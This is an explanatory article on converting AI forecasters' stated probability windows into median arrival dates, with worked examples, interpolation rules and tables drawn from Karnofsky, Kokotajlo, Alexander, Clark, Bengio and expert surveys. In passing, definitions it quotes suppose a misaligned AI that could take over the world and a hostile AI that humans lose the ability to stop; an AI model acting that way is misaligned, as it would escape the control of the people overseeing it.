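# Converting stated probability windows for transformative AI into median arrival dates

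## What a stated window says and what it leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of capability or influence on the world. Forecasters often give it as a window, which is a period and the chance that the arrival falls within it. In *AI Timelines*, a September 2021 post on his blog, Holden Karnofsky gave three windows for transformative AI, which he defined as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had produced many of the technical reports behind his estimate.

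All three windows open in 2021, so each figure is a cumulative probability, the chance that transformative AI has arrived by a given date. Together they give three points on a curve that cannot fall. Subtraction (not Karnofsky's own) gives the probability for each period: a little over 10 percentage points between 2021 and 2036, a little under 40 between 2036 and 2060, and about 17 between 2060 and 2100. The remaining third, the residual probability, covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. Karnofsky gave no figure for 2030 or 2045 and no single most likely year.

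### The parts of a forecast

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. A forecaster with a complete view would have a credence for every year, and most of the terms in this field describe one feature of that list. The figures below, from an imaginary forecaster at the start of 2030, show how the terms differ.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability | Yearly chance |
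|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2031 | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| 2032 | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 2033 | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| 2034 | 10% | 80% | 33% |
| 2060 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The modal year, the most likely one, is 2031. The median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, falls in 2032. The mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 0.10 × 2030 + 0.30 × 2031 + 0.20 × 2032 + 0.10 × 2033 + 0.10 × 2034 + 0.20 × 2060, or about 2037. The forecaster gives 2037 no chance, but the 20% on 2060 makes the mean that late. If that 20% were on 2160 instead, the mean would be about 2057, while the mode and median would not change. If it stood for "never", the mean would be undefined. For this reason, AI forecasters usually report medians.

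A percentile date is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given percentage. In the table, the 10th percentile date is 2030 and the 80th is 2034, so low percentiles are early dates. Some people count in the other direction. In March 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that we were "around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2021 (quoted by Rob Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast). He probably meant that AI had moved faster than in about 90% of the courses he had thought possible, since he went on to warn that a fast takeoff could start very soon. Read as a percentile date, his phrase would instead mean that he had once given a 90% chance to arrival by early 2026.

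The yearly chance is the chance of arrival in a given year if arrival hasn't happened before then. (Statisticians call the continuous version the hazard rate.) In the table, 2032 has a probability of 20%, but only 60% of the total is left when that year begins, so its yearly chance is 20 out of 60, or one third. The forecaster thinks arrival is more likely in 2031 than in 2032, but if it hasn't happened by the start of 2032, they would give that year the same one-third chance they would have given 2031 at its start.

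Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, considers 2028 the most likely single year (the mode), but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, his 10th percentile is 2027, and his 90th is after 2050. Journalists can easily misreport the 2028 mode as the year he expects.

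### Which event the window is for

Forecasters define transformative AI by its effects. Karnofsky's "qualitatively different future" is loose, but *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post in the same series, ties the same three figures to something more specific, AI that is "PASTA-like enough to qualify" as transformative. PASTA is his name for AI systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Ord uses the term "transformative AI" for systems that could take over the world if they were misaligned and that are doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. The gap between that and Karnofsky's 2060 may come partly from Ord's five more years of evidence and partly from the difference in definition.

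Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability, roughly as AI that matches people across cognitive work. Forecasters set different thresholds for it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The forecasting site Metaculus uses four conditions, one of which requires robotic skill. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, argues that these conditions are too strict because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too lax because a model could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

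Two further milestones come from a series of surveys run by the research group AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from the autumn of 2023. Although the two milestones sound nearly the same, the combined answers reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. A wide gap remained in a later round, with answers collected in December 2024, for which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives 2042 and 2098.

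Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and that the FAOL question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have pictured machines replacing workers, although both questions specified feasibility rather than adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods that cites the survey, makes the same mistake when it describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

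Deployment is a separate event and needs its own window. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs and AI actually doing half of them.

Windows for different milestones therefore describe different events, and arithmetic alone cannot convert one into another. But if reaching a hard milestone guarantees that an easier one has been reached, the hard one cannot have a higher cumulative probability at any date, or an earlier median. Karnofsky relied on this when he compared forecasts of several milestones. He wrote that they all concerned something at least as capable as PASTA, so they should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA. Grilo and Holm (2022) mostly accepted the point in their critique of his estimate, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. They added that PASTA might be more capable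 than AGI as Metaculus defines it, in which case the Metaculus forecast would, if anything, overstate the chance of PASTA. They also asked Karnofsky for a more concrete definition of transformative AI.

### Why people convert windows

The most common reason to convert a stated window is to compare it with another forecast. Karnofsky gives a probability for each of several years, while Alexander starts from set probabilities and estimates when each will be reached. Surveys use both forms, which researchers call fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. The only probability for which both men give a date is 50%, which Karnofsky puts at 2060 and Alexander at 2034. Alexander puts 25% at 2027, but comparing the two forecasts at that level requires estimating when, between 2036 and 2060, Karnofsky's probability reaches 25%.

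80,000 Hours faced this problem when comparing five groups of forecasters and chose the 25% date as the common scale. One group, the forecasting team Samotsvety, had given about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, from which the review inferred a 25% chance by about 2029. This small adjustment is reasonable. The comparison's larger weakness is that the groups were not all forecasting the same milestone. The published AI researchers were forecasting HLMI, three groups were using the four-part Metaculus definition, and the company leaders had no clear definition.

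Conversion also lets readers track one person's forecasts over time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. The project defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the milestone and percentile stayed the same, the shift is a real change of mind. Wiblin's forecasts are harder to track because he gave no probabilities. He said in July 2026 that his timelines had shortened by about a year, but he called fully automated AI research only "imaginable" in 2027 and "plausible" in 2028.

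Pooling several people's answers into one forecast also requires curves. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a curve to each person's points, and then averaged the curves.

Planners need to know more of the distribution than a single date. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On these figures, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

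### One point, many curves

The main difficulty is that a window fixes only one point on the cumulative probability curve, and many curves pass through that point. Someone who says only "10% by 2036" might think that arrival is nearly certain by 2045, or that it will probably never happen.

The forecasts that Karnofsky compared with his own show how much such curves can differ. One came from a survey of AI researchers. Another, "biological anchors", estimates when it will become affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain. "Semi-informative priors", by design, uses almost no information about AI except how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in and the fact that they have not yet succeeded.

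| Forecast | By 2036 | Middle date | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own estimate | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

The semi-informative forecast for 2036 is only slightly below the "more than 10%" of two others. By 2100 it is 20% and biological anchors is 80%, a gap that could not be predicted from the 2036 figures alone. The semi-informative forecast has no median within the period it covers, because the remaining 80% of its probability is for arrival after 2100 or never.

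Stating more points reduces the number of curves that fit a forecast, but many still do. Karnofsky's three points allow a cumulative probability for 2045 anywhere between about 10% and about 50%, because the curve cannot fall and must pass through those two levels in 2036 and 2060. Spreading the 40 percentage points between those dates evenly over the 24 years gives 25% by 2045 (10 + 9 × 40/24). Another curve through the same points could give 15%, or 40%. All of these curves reach 50% in 2060, so Karnofsky's median is much firmer than the rest of his curve. For a forecaster who states only "10% by 2036", the median is as much a guess as the rest of the curve.

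Survey analysts face the same choice with every respondent. Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, a standard family of smooth, lopsided distributions. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through three points. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports a reanalysis with flexible curves that can match each person's answers exactly, but the analyst must still decide what happens between those answers.

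A full conversion takes seven steps, though a statement as detailed as Karnofsky's makes some of them short:

1. Read the statement: establish the milestone, the start and end of each window, any condition attached, and what words such as "about" or "more than" do to the numbers.
2. Find the median date, if the statement contains one or allows an estimate.
3. Fill in the curve between and beyond the stated points, and name the assumption that does the filling.
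4. Deal with the residual probability by deciding how much of it stands for late arrival and how much for none.
5. Update the curve for any years that have passed without arrival since the forecaster spoke.
6. Pool it with other people's curves, where the aim is a joint forecast for a single milestone.
7. Report the result with its range and its assumptions, and keep the forecaster's own figures apart from those that the conversion added.

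## Turning the words into dates and probabilities

Forecasters rarely speak in points on a curve. One will say that AGI is about 20 years off, another that it won't come before 2050, and anyone comparing the two has to decide which date and which probability the words stand for. A workable procedure is to write down five things:

1. The milestone, in the forecaster's own definition.
2. The date from which the years run, normally the day of the statement.
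3. The end date, to the month if the window is short.
4. The probability. If the forecaster gave none, write down only the least that the words commit them to.
5. The kind of figure: exact, approximate, a floor ("more than 10%") or a ceiling ("at most 10%"). Any condition belongs here too.

Even Karnofsky's careful statement needs some interpretation. He gave both a length and an end date for each window: "within 15 years (by 2036)" and "within 40 years (by 2060)". The second pair doesn't match, because forty years from September 2021 is September 2061. It is better to keep the end dates, since he also used 2036, 2060 and 2100 when he summarised other people's forecasts.

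He did not say whether "by 2036" includes 2036 itself, but the round numbers of years he gave suggest that it does. From September 2021, the end of 2036 is 15.3 years away and its start is 14.3. The end of 2060 is 39.3 years away and its start is 38.3. In both cases, the end of the year is closer to his round number.

When someone else compiles a forecaster's dates, the milestone behind each date is easy to lose. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecaster Eli Lifland lists his own and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI since 2018. He enters 2030 for Kokotajlo in November 2020, but Kokotajlo's remark gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would happen by 2030. The November 2023 entry is based on when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. These may be fair stand-ins for AGI, but some of the difference between such entries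 could come from the change of milestone.

### Floors and ceilings

A minimum probability by a given year sets the latest possible date for the corresponding percentile. Karnofsky's "more than 10% by 2036" means that his 10th percentile date is 2036 or earlier. If someone instead gives at most 10% by 2036, their 10th percentile date is 2036 or later. Entering exactly 10% for Karnofsky therefore assumes the lowest probability consistent with his statement, though 12% or 30% would fit it equally well.

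A forecast that gives only a minimum probability can also stay the same when the forecaster's estimate changes. Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and put its chance at more than 10% within 20 years. In 2021 he said more than 10% within 15 years. Both windows end in 2036. His probability for that date could have stayed at 11% or risen from 11% to 25%, and he could have used the same words in either case.

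Sometimes the floor is far below what the forecaster believes. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), Karnofsky wrote that he did not see how anyone could put the probability of transformative AI this century below about one third. He was arguing with people who gave much lower numbers, and one third was the lowest he found defensible. His own estimate a few months earlier was about two-thirds, so treating the floor as his forecast would halve it.

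### One collection of predictions, two codings

Many public predictions come with no probability. Two groups have tried to put the same collection of these predictions on a common scale, and their results show how much the estimates depend on the conversion rules.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected 257 predictions about AI from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of these 95 to a single "median" date. Armstrong, who did the coding, took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and used the 50% year if the predictor had given one. If someone had predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, he used that date without correcting it, because the list held roughly equal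 numbers of each. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he read extracts from the source and judged whether the predictor meant a range or an end date.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a different scheme. The group cut the 95 entries to 65, removing duplicates, survey summaries and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, among others. It then recorded one or both of two dates for each statement:

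- The *minimum probable year* (minPY) is the earliest year by which, going by the statement, AI is more likely than not to exist.
- The *maximum improbable year* (maxIY) is the latest year by which, going by the statement, AI is still less likely than not to exist.

"AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both maxIY and minPY. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 but no minPY, because the speaker has not said when AI becomes likely.

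The table below applies both schemes to five common phrases, all spoken at the start of 2026. The dates follow from each group's published rules rather than its spreadsheet.

| Statement | The least it implies | Armstrong's "median" | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Within 20 years" | over 50% by 2046 | 2036 or 2046, depending on the coder | 2046 | none |
| "In about 20 years" | about 50% by 2046 | 2046 | 2046 | 2046 |
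| "Not before 2050" | under 50% by 2050 | 2050, the only date given | none | 2050 |
| "5 to 20 years" | under 50% by 2031, over 50% by 2046 | 2038 | 2046 | 2031 |
| "Never" | over 50% on no arrival at any date | none | none | no last year |

The second column is deliberately weak. Most people who say "not before 2050" probably mean that earlier arrival is very unlikely, perhaps 5% or 10%, but readers can't tell which from the words. "Never" is the only phrase that rules out a median, because the cumulative curve cannot reach 50% if more than half of the probability is on no arrival.

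Armstrong's scheme has trouble with the first two rows. If a coder treats "within about 100 years" as a range, its midpoint is 50 years away, while "in about 100 years" is coded as 100 years away. As AI Impacts points out, two people who use these phrases probably don't hold views 50 years apart.

The minPY has the opposite weakness, because it keeps whatever date the speaker happened to mention. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before 3000AD gets a minPY of 3000, even if they expect it within decades. Similarly, someone who thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020 and is asked "will there be AI in 2060?" will say yes and be recorded under 2060. Predictors' true 50% dates therefore tend to be earlier than their minPYs, so a converter should use a minPY only as a latest date for the median.

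These problems partly cancel out over the whole collection. The median is 2030 for Armstrong's dates, 2033 for maxIY and 2037 for minPY. Armstrong's dates still have a median of 2030 in the reduced set of 65, so the seven-year spread comes from the coding, not the deletions. That spread is tolerable in a summary of 65 people, but the error in a single statement can be several decades, as the 100-year example shows.

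AI Impacts also found that surveys of similar groups gave medians roughly a decade later than the public predictions did. It suggests this is because people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them. The true gap may be wider, because a minPY can be later than the predictor's real median, while survey dates are often real medians.

The surveys in that comparison also needed coding. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists three that asked for a date without naming a probability, and the group could not tell whether respondents meant their 50% year. One of them, AI@50, had a median after 2056, and the comparison uses 2056, the earliest date that result allows. Another, by Klein, had a median between 2030 and 2050, and the comparison uses 2050, the latest date in that range.

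Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, depends on a coding mistake of another kind. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was reached. One entry was "expert authority", which the analysis apparently treated as a label for experts. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, which does not affect the median dates.

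### What a year means

For short windows, it matters which part of a year the forecaster means. In his list of past forecasts, Lifland treats a year given without further detail as its midpoint, so a median of 2030 becomes 2030.5. He enters the end of 2029 as 2030.0 and December 2030 as 2030.95.

This convention is sensible, but it can make a forecast appear to change when it hasn't. Kokotajlo gave his median as the end of 2029 in August 2025 and as "around 2030" in November, which the convention converts into a delay of half a year. Lifland gave his as 2035 in November 2025 and as January 2035 two months later, which becomes a shift of half a year earlier. Each may have changed his mind slightly, or may equally have held the same view and stated it more or less precisely.

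The midpoint suits a year that someone names as a median. It doesn't suit "by 2027", which sets a deadline at either the start or the end of the year. Scott Alexander's 25% chance of AGI "by 2027" shows how much can depend on this, because he published it on June 11, 2026. Suppose that the yearly chance, h, is constant over a window of t years. The chance of no arrival in the window is then (1 − h)^t. Setting this equal to 75% gives h = 1 − 0.75^(1/t). The results (not Alexander's own) are:

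- If he meant the end of 2027, t is 1.56 years and the yearly chance is about 17%.
- If he meant the start of 2027, t is 0.56 years and the yearly chance is about 40%. Rounding t to half a year raises it to 44%.

Alexander's footnote to the date does not settle the matter directly, but it favours the end of 2027. In it he says he has not changed his mind since *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AGI arrives during 2027, and recalls giving only about a 20% chance to events moving that fast, so he would be unlikely to give 25% to AGI arriving before 2027 begins. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten also read the date as the end of 2027. One took Alexander to mean a 25% chance of AGI "next year", and a bet proposed in the same discussion ran to the end of 2027. About 17% is therefore the better figure.

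In another footnote, he says that all his timelines assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Later in the post, he gives about a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. His unconditional probability of AGI by 2027 must therefore be somewhat lower than 25%, and the difference could be large for later dates.

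Whether a deadline means the start or the end of the stated year matters much less for long windows. For Alexander's 50% by 2034, using the start of the year instead of the end raises the average yearly chance only from about 8% to 9%. For Karnofsky's 2060, the effect is negligible.

### Ranges and their coverage

A range such as "5 to 20 years" is incomplete without its coverage, the probability the forecaster gives to arrival within that range. Many forecasters omit the coverage or use different levels, which makes their ranges hard to plot side by side.

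FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* presents a 2026 chart of how 15 people and groups have moved their AGI dates since 2023, with an "approximate" confidence interval around each median. The forecasters used several kinds of interval, and the chart's author had to guess or extrapolate to convert them all to 80% intervals. The author also rounded the forecast dates to four points in time, so a statement from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. The author admits that calling some of the definitions equivalent is a stretch. The chart is probably a safe guide to the direction in which a person's median moved, but the widths of its intervals are much less reliable.

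The chart includes Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. His statements from the summer of 2023 show why it's worth finding the original source. In a Q&A on his blog dated 24 June, he gave 5 to 20 years as a 95% confidence interval for superhuman intelligence. A month later, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI was plausible within "a few years to a couple of decades", but gave no probability for that range. On 12 August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he again gave 5 to 20 years, but for human-level AI and "with 90% confidence".

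Bengio gave a range of 5 to 20 years in both June and August, but the probability he attached to it and the milestone changed. He expects superhuman AI to follow from human-level AI, so he may not have been separating the two carefully. He also described his earlier view differently, as 20 to 100 years in June and "decades to centuries" in August.

Coverage has its largest effect at the ends of the range. Bengio did not say how he would divide the probability outside the range, but if we assume an equal split, the August statement gives a 5% chance of human-level AI before August 2028 and a 5% chance that it arrives after August 2043 or never. Each figure would be 2.5% at 95% coverage and 10% at 80% coverage, a fourfold difference in the chance of arrival within the first five years.

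Drawing his range as an 80% interval would therefore make him look less certain than he was. Narrowing it to an 80% interval requires assuming a shape for the probability curve. On a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time, a 90% interval of 5 to 20 years corresponds to an 80% interval of about 5.8 to 17.2 years. If 5 to 20 years were instead a 95% interval, the 80% interval would be about 6.4 to 15.7 years. The Senate testimony alone gives neither exact endpoints nor a coverage, but a reader who had only that could still treat 5 to 20 years first as an 80% interval and then as a 95% interval, and see whether their answer changes.

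## Finding the median date

A forecaster who names a 50% date, as Karnofsky does, has already given the median. If they instead give one date with a probability below 50% and a later date with a probability above 50%, the median lies between the two. If they give only a single window with a probability below 50%, the median lies beyond the window. Ranges and most likely years need separate methods.

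### Probabilities on both sides of 50%

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave two such probabilities for AI research with no human involvement, the point at which a frontier model can train its own successor. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028 and added that he would say 30% if pushed for "a 2027 probability". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports the second figure as 30% "by 2027", which could mean by the start or the end of that year.

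The essay favours the end. Clark treats 2026 separately, as a year in which he does not expect the milestone, and offers the 30% while explaining why he does not expect it in 2027 either. His cumulative probability is therefore about 30% at the end of 2027 and about 60% at the end of 2028. To reach 50%, it has to gain 20 of the 30 percentage points between those figures. If the 30 points fall evenly over 2028, that takes two-thirds of the year, which puts the median in late August 2028 (the calculation is not Clark's). In general:

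median = earlier date + gap between the dates × (50 − earlier %) / (later % − earlier %)

Other assumptions move this date very little. With a constant yearly chance during 2028, the chance of no arrival falls from 70% to 40% and passes 50% after ln(0.70/0.50) / ln(0.70/0.40) = 0.60 of the year, in early August. If Clark meant 30% for 2027 alone and would add 5% for 2026, the even spread also gives early August. He writes "60%+" at the start of the essay, so 60% may be a floor, and a figure of 70% would bring the median forward to about 1 July. Taking "by 2027" to mean the start of the year has a larger effect, giving a median around 1 May. Any curve that passes through 30% at the end of 2027 and 60% at the end of 2028 has its median in 2028.

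The date also applies only to the milestone Clark defined. He thinks a proof of concept, in which a non-frontier model trains its successor, could come within a year or two of his essay.

Interpolation becomes less reliable as the gap between the dates widens. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people spent four months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. They included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports that the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 74.8% chance that he would by 2100. Spreading the increase evenly over those 50 years gives a median of about 2077, while assuming a constant yearly chance gives about 2070.

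The experts in the tournament gave 45.5% by 2050 and 85% by 2100. The gap is again 50 years, but the two methods now give medians of 2056 and 2053. The probability has to rise only 4.5 points after 2050 to reach 50%, so the curve's shape over the rest of the century hardly affects the median.

### A single window

Converting "10% within 15 years" to a median requires extending the cumulative probability curve from that one point to 50%. Let *p* be the stated chance as a fraction, *n* the length of the window in years and *m* the number of years from the statement to the median. Four simple assumptions about the yearly chance each give a rule for calculating *m*.

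- **Constant yearly chance.** The chance of no arrival is 1 − *p* after *n* years, so it is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*n*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives *m* = *n* × ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*).
- **Even spread.** Every year receives the same share of the total probability, *p*/*n*. Reaching 50% therefore takes *m* = *n* × 0.5/*p* years. The yearly chance rises slowly under this rule, because each equal share comes out of a smaller remainder, and arrival is certain after *n*/*p* years.
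- **Rising yearly chance.** The hazard rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to time, so it is *ct* after *t* years, for some constant *c*. The chance of no arrival is then e^(−*ct*²/2). The window requires *cn*²/2 = −ln(1 − *p*), and the median requires *cm*²/2 = −ln 0.5. Dividing one equation by the other and taking the square root gives *m* = *n* × √(ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)).
- **Falling yearly chance.** The chance of no arrival after *t* years is *k*/(*k* + *t*), for some constant *k*, and the hazard rate is 1/(*k* + *t*). It falls over time, as it would for someone who takes each year of failure as a sign that the problem is hard. The chance of no arrival reaches one half when *t* = *k*, so *k* is the median. The window requires *k*/(*k* + *n*) = 1 − *p*, which gives *m* = *n* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

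The table gives the median under each rule as a multiple of the window's length. For "30% within 20 years", a constant yearly chance puts the median 1.94 × 20, or about 39, years away.

| Stated chance | Constant | Even spread | Rising | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.58 | 5.00 | 2.56 | 9.00 |
| 20% | 3.11 | 2.50 | 1.76 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 1.94 | 1.67 | 1.39 | 2.33 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.50 |
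| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

All four rules agree when the stated chance is 50%, because the end of the window is then the median. At 40%, the latest median is about 1.3 times as far away as the earliest, and at 10% it is 3.5 times as far. Small errors in the stated chance also matter more when the chance is low. With a constant yearly chance and a 15-year window, changing 10% to 12% moves the median from 99 years away to 81. If a forecaster gives several windows, all with chances below 50%, the converter should therefore use the one with the highest chance.

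Above 50%, the median lies inside the window, and the falling rule gives the earliest date instead of the latest.

### Kokotajlo's early forecasts

Lifland made this kind of conversion twice when he charted Kokotajlo's past AGI medians for AI Futures Project. On Metaculus in 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040. Lifland writes that this "maybe means something like 2070 median". By early 2020, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance by 2040, this time for HLMI, and Lifland lists the median as maybe 2050. He does not say how he arrived at either date.

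The table applies the four rules to both statements. Here and below, the window length is the difference between the two calendar years, the count starts when the forecaster spoke, and the table shows the year in which each result falls.

| Method | 30% by 2040, said in 2018 | 40% by 2040, said in early 2020 | Change in median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2049 | 2043 | 6 years earlier |
| Even spread | 2055 | 2045 | 10 years earlier |
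| Constant | 2061 | 2047 | 14 years earlier |
| Falling | 2069 | 2050 | 19 years earlier |
| Lifland's estimate | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years earlier |

The falling rule comes within a year of Lifland's guess both times. This is weak evidence that he reasoned that way, because he gave round decades and hedged both of them. He may just have thought that Kokotajlo's early forecasts had a long tail. He knows Kokotajlo's views well, so his guesses could be better than any formula.

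The size of the change matters more for readers of the chart, which shows Kokotajlo's median falling by 20 years between 2018 and early 2020. He said only that his probability for 2040 had risen by 10 points. Under the rising rule, his two statements amount to a change of six years. Most of the chart's entries from 2021 onwards are medians that Kokotajlo stated himself, so they are much more reliable than these two.

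### Testing the rules on known medians

Some forecasters, including Karnofsky, Lifland and Ajeya Cotra, state both a probability for an early window and a median, so a converter can estimate the median from the window alone and compare it with the stated one. In July 2022, Lifland gave about 20% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Cotra recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that she gave about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050 when she posted her biological anchors report in September 2020.

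The other rows in the table below come from groups or models. The count for the survey of AI researchers and the semi-informative forecast starts from Karnofsky's 2021 summary. The superforecasters' row uses the Bostrom question.

| Forecast | Window used | Rising | Even spread | Constant | Falling | Median given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10% by 2036 | 2060 | 2096 | 2120 | 2156 | 2060 |
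| Lifland | 20% by 2036 | 2047 | 2057 | 2066 | 2078 | 2050 |
| Cotra | 15% by 2036 | 2053 | 2074 | 2088 | 2111 | 2050 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% by 2036 | 2048 | 2059 | 2068 | 2081 | 2060 |
| Superforecasters | 20.5% by 2050 | 2071 | 2091 | 2107 | 2131 | between 2050 and 2100 |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% by 2036 | 2064 | 2115 | 2146 | 2194 | none by 2100 |

The rising rule comes closest for all three individuals. It matches Karnofsky's median and misses Lifland's and Cotra's by three years each. A constant yearly chance, probably the assumption most people would try first, gives medians that are 16 years too late for Lifland, 38 for Cotra and 60 for Karnofsky.

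Karnofsky's exact match is partly luck, because he said "more than 10%" and the table uses 10%. If his real figure for 2036 was 20%, the rising rule would give a median of 2048 and the even spread would give 2059, so the even spread would look like the right rule.

The three individuals also don't provide three independent tests. Karnofsky based his estimate partly on Cotra's report, and Lifland told the AI Futures Project's readers that his earlier view had been roughly the same as Karnofsky's. All three spoke within two years of each other and gave a figure for 2036. They may share a single picture of AI progress, in which the chance of success grows as computing power gets cheaper.

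The rising rule is not the best fit for the survey or the semi-informative forecast. The even spread comes closest for the survey, even if the count starts as early as 2016 to allow for respondents having answered before Karnofsky wrote. For the semi-informative forecast, the rising rule puts the median in 2064, but the forecast reaches only 20% by 2100. Even the falling rule gives too high a probability, about 31% by 2100.

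These cases show that no single rule works for everyone, and that assuming a constant yearly chance can produce an error of decades. They don't show which rule suits a forecaster who has given only one window, and the best guide there is the forecaster's reasoning. Someone who expects a trend in computing power to cross a threshold probably has a rising yearly chance in mind, at least until the threshold, while someone who argues mainly from decades of failed attempts probably has a falling one in mind.

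Karnofsky's last window gives a further reason for caution, because the falling rule, which was 96 years out on his first window, is the most accurate of the four on this one. If he had said only "two-thirds by 2100", the rising rule would put his median in 2084, the even spread in 2080, the constant rule in 2071 and the falling rule in 2061.

The reversal follows from his three figures, which imply an average yearly chance of about 0.7% up to 2036, 2.4% from 2036 to 2060 and 1.0% from 2060 to 2100. Because the yearly chance rises and then falls, a rule that works for extending an early window forwards can fail when used to work backwards from a late one.

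When the forecaster's reasons are unknown, it is better to report the range of medians the four rules give than to pick one rule. For a forecast of 40% by 2040 made in early 2020, the range is 2043 to 2050, which is narrow enough to be useful. For a forecast of 10% by 2036 made in 2021, the range is 2060 to 2156, so the forecast does not determine a median.

### A range

If a forecaster leaves equal probability on either side of a range, the median lies inside it, and the natural estimate is either the arithmetic or the geometric midpoint. For Yoshua Bengio's "5 to 20 years", counted from August 2023, the arithmetic midpoint is (5 + 20)/2, or 12.5 years, which gives early 2036. The geometric midpoint is √(5 × 20), or 10 years, which is twice the shortest wait and half the longest, and gives August 2033.

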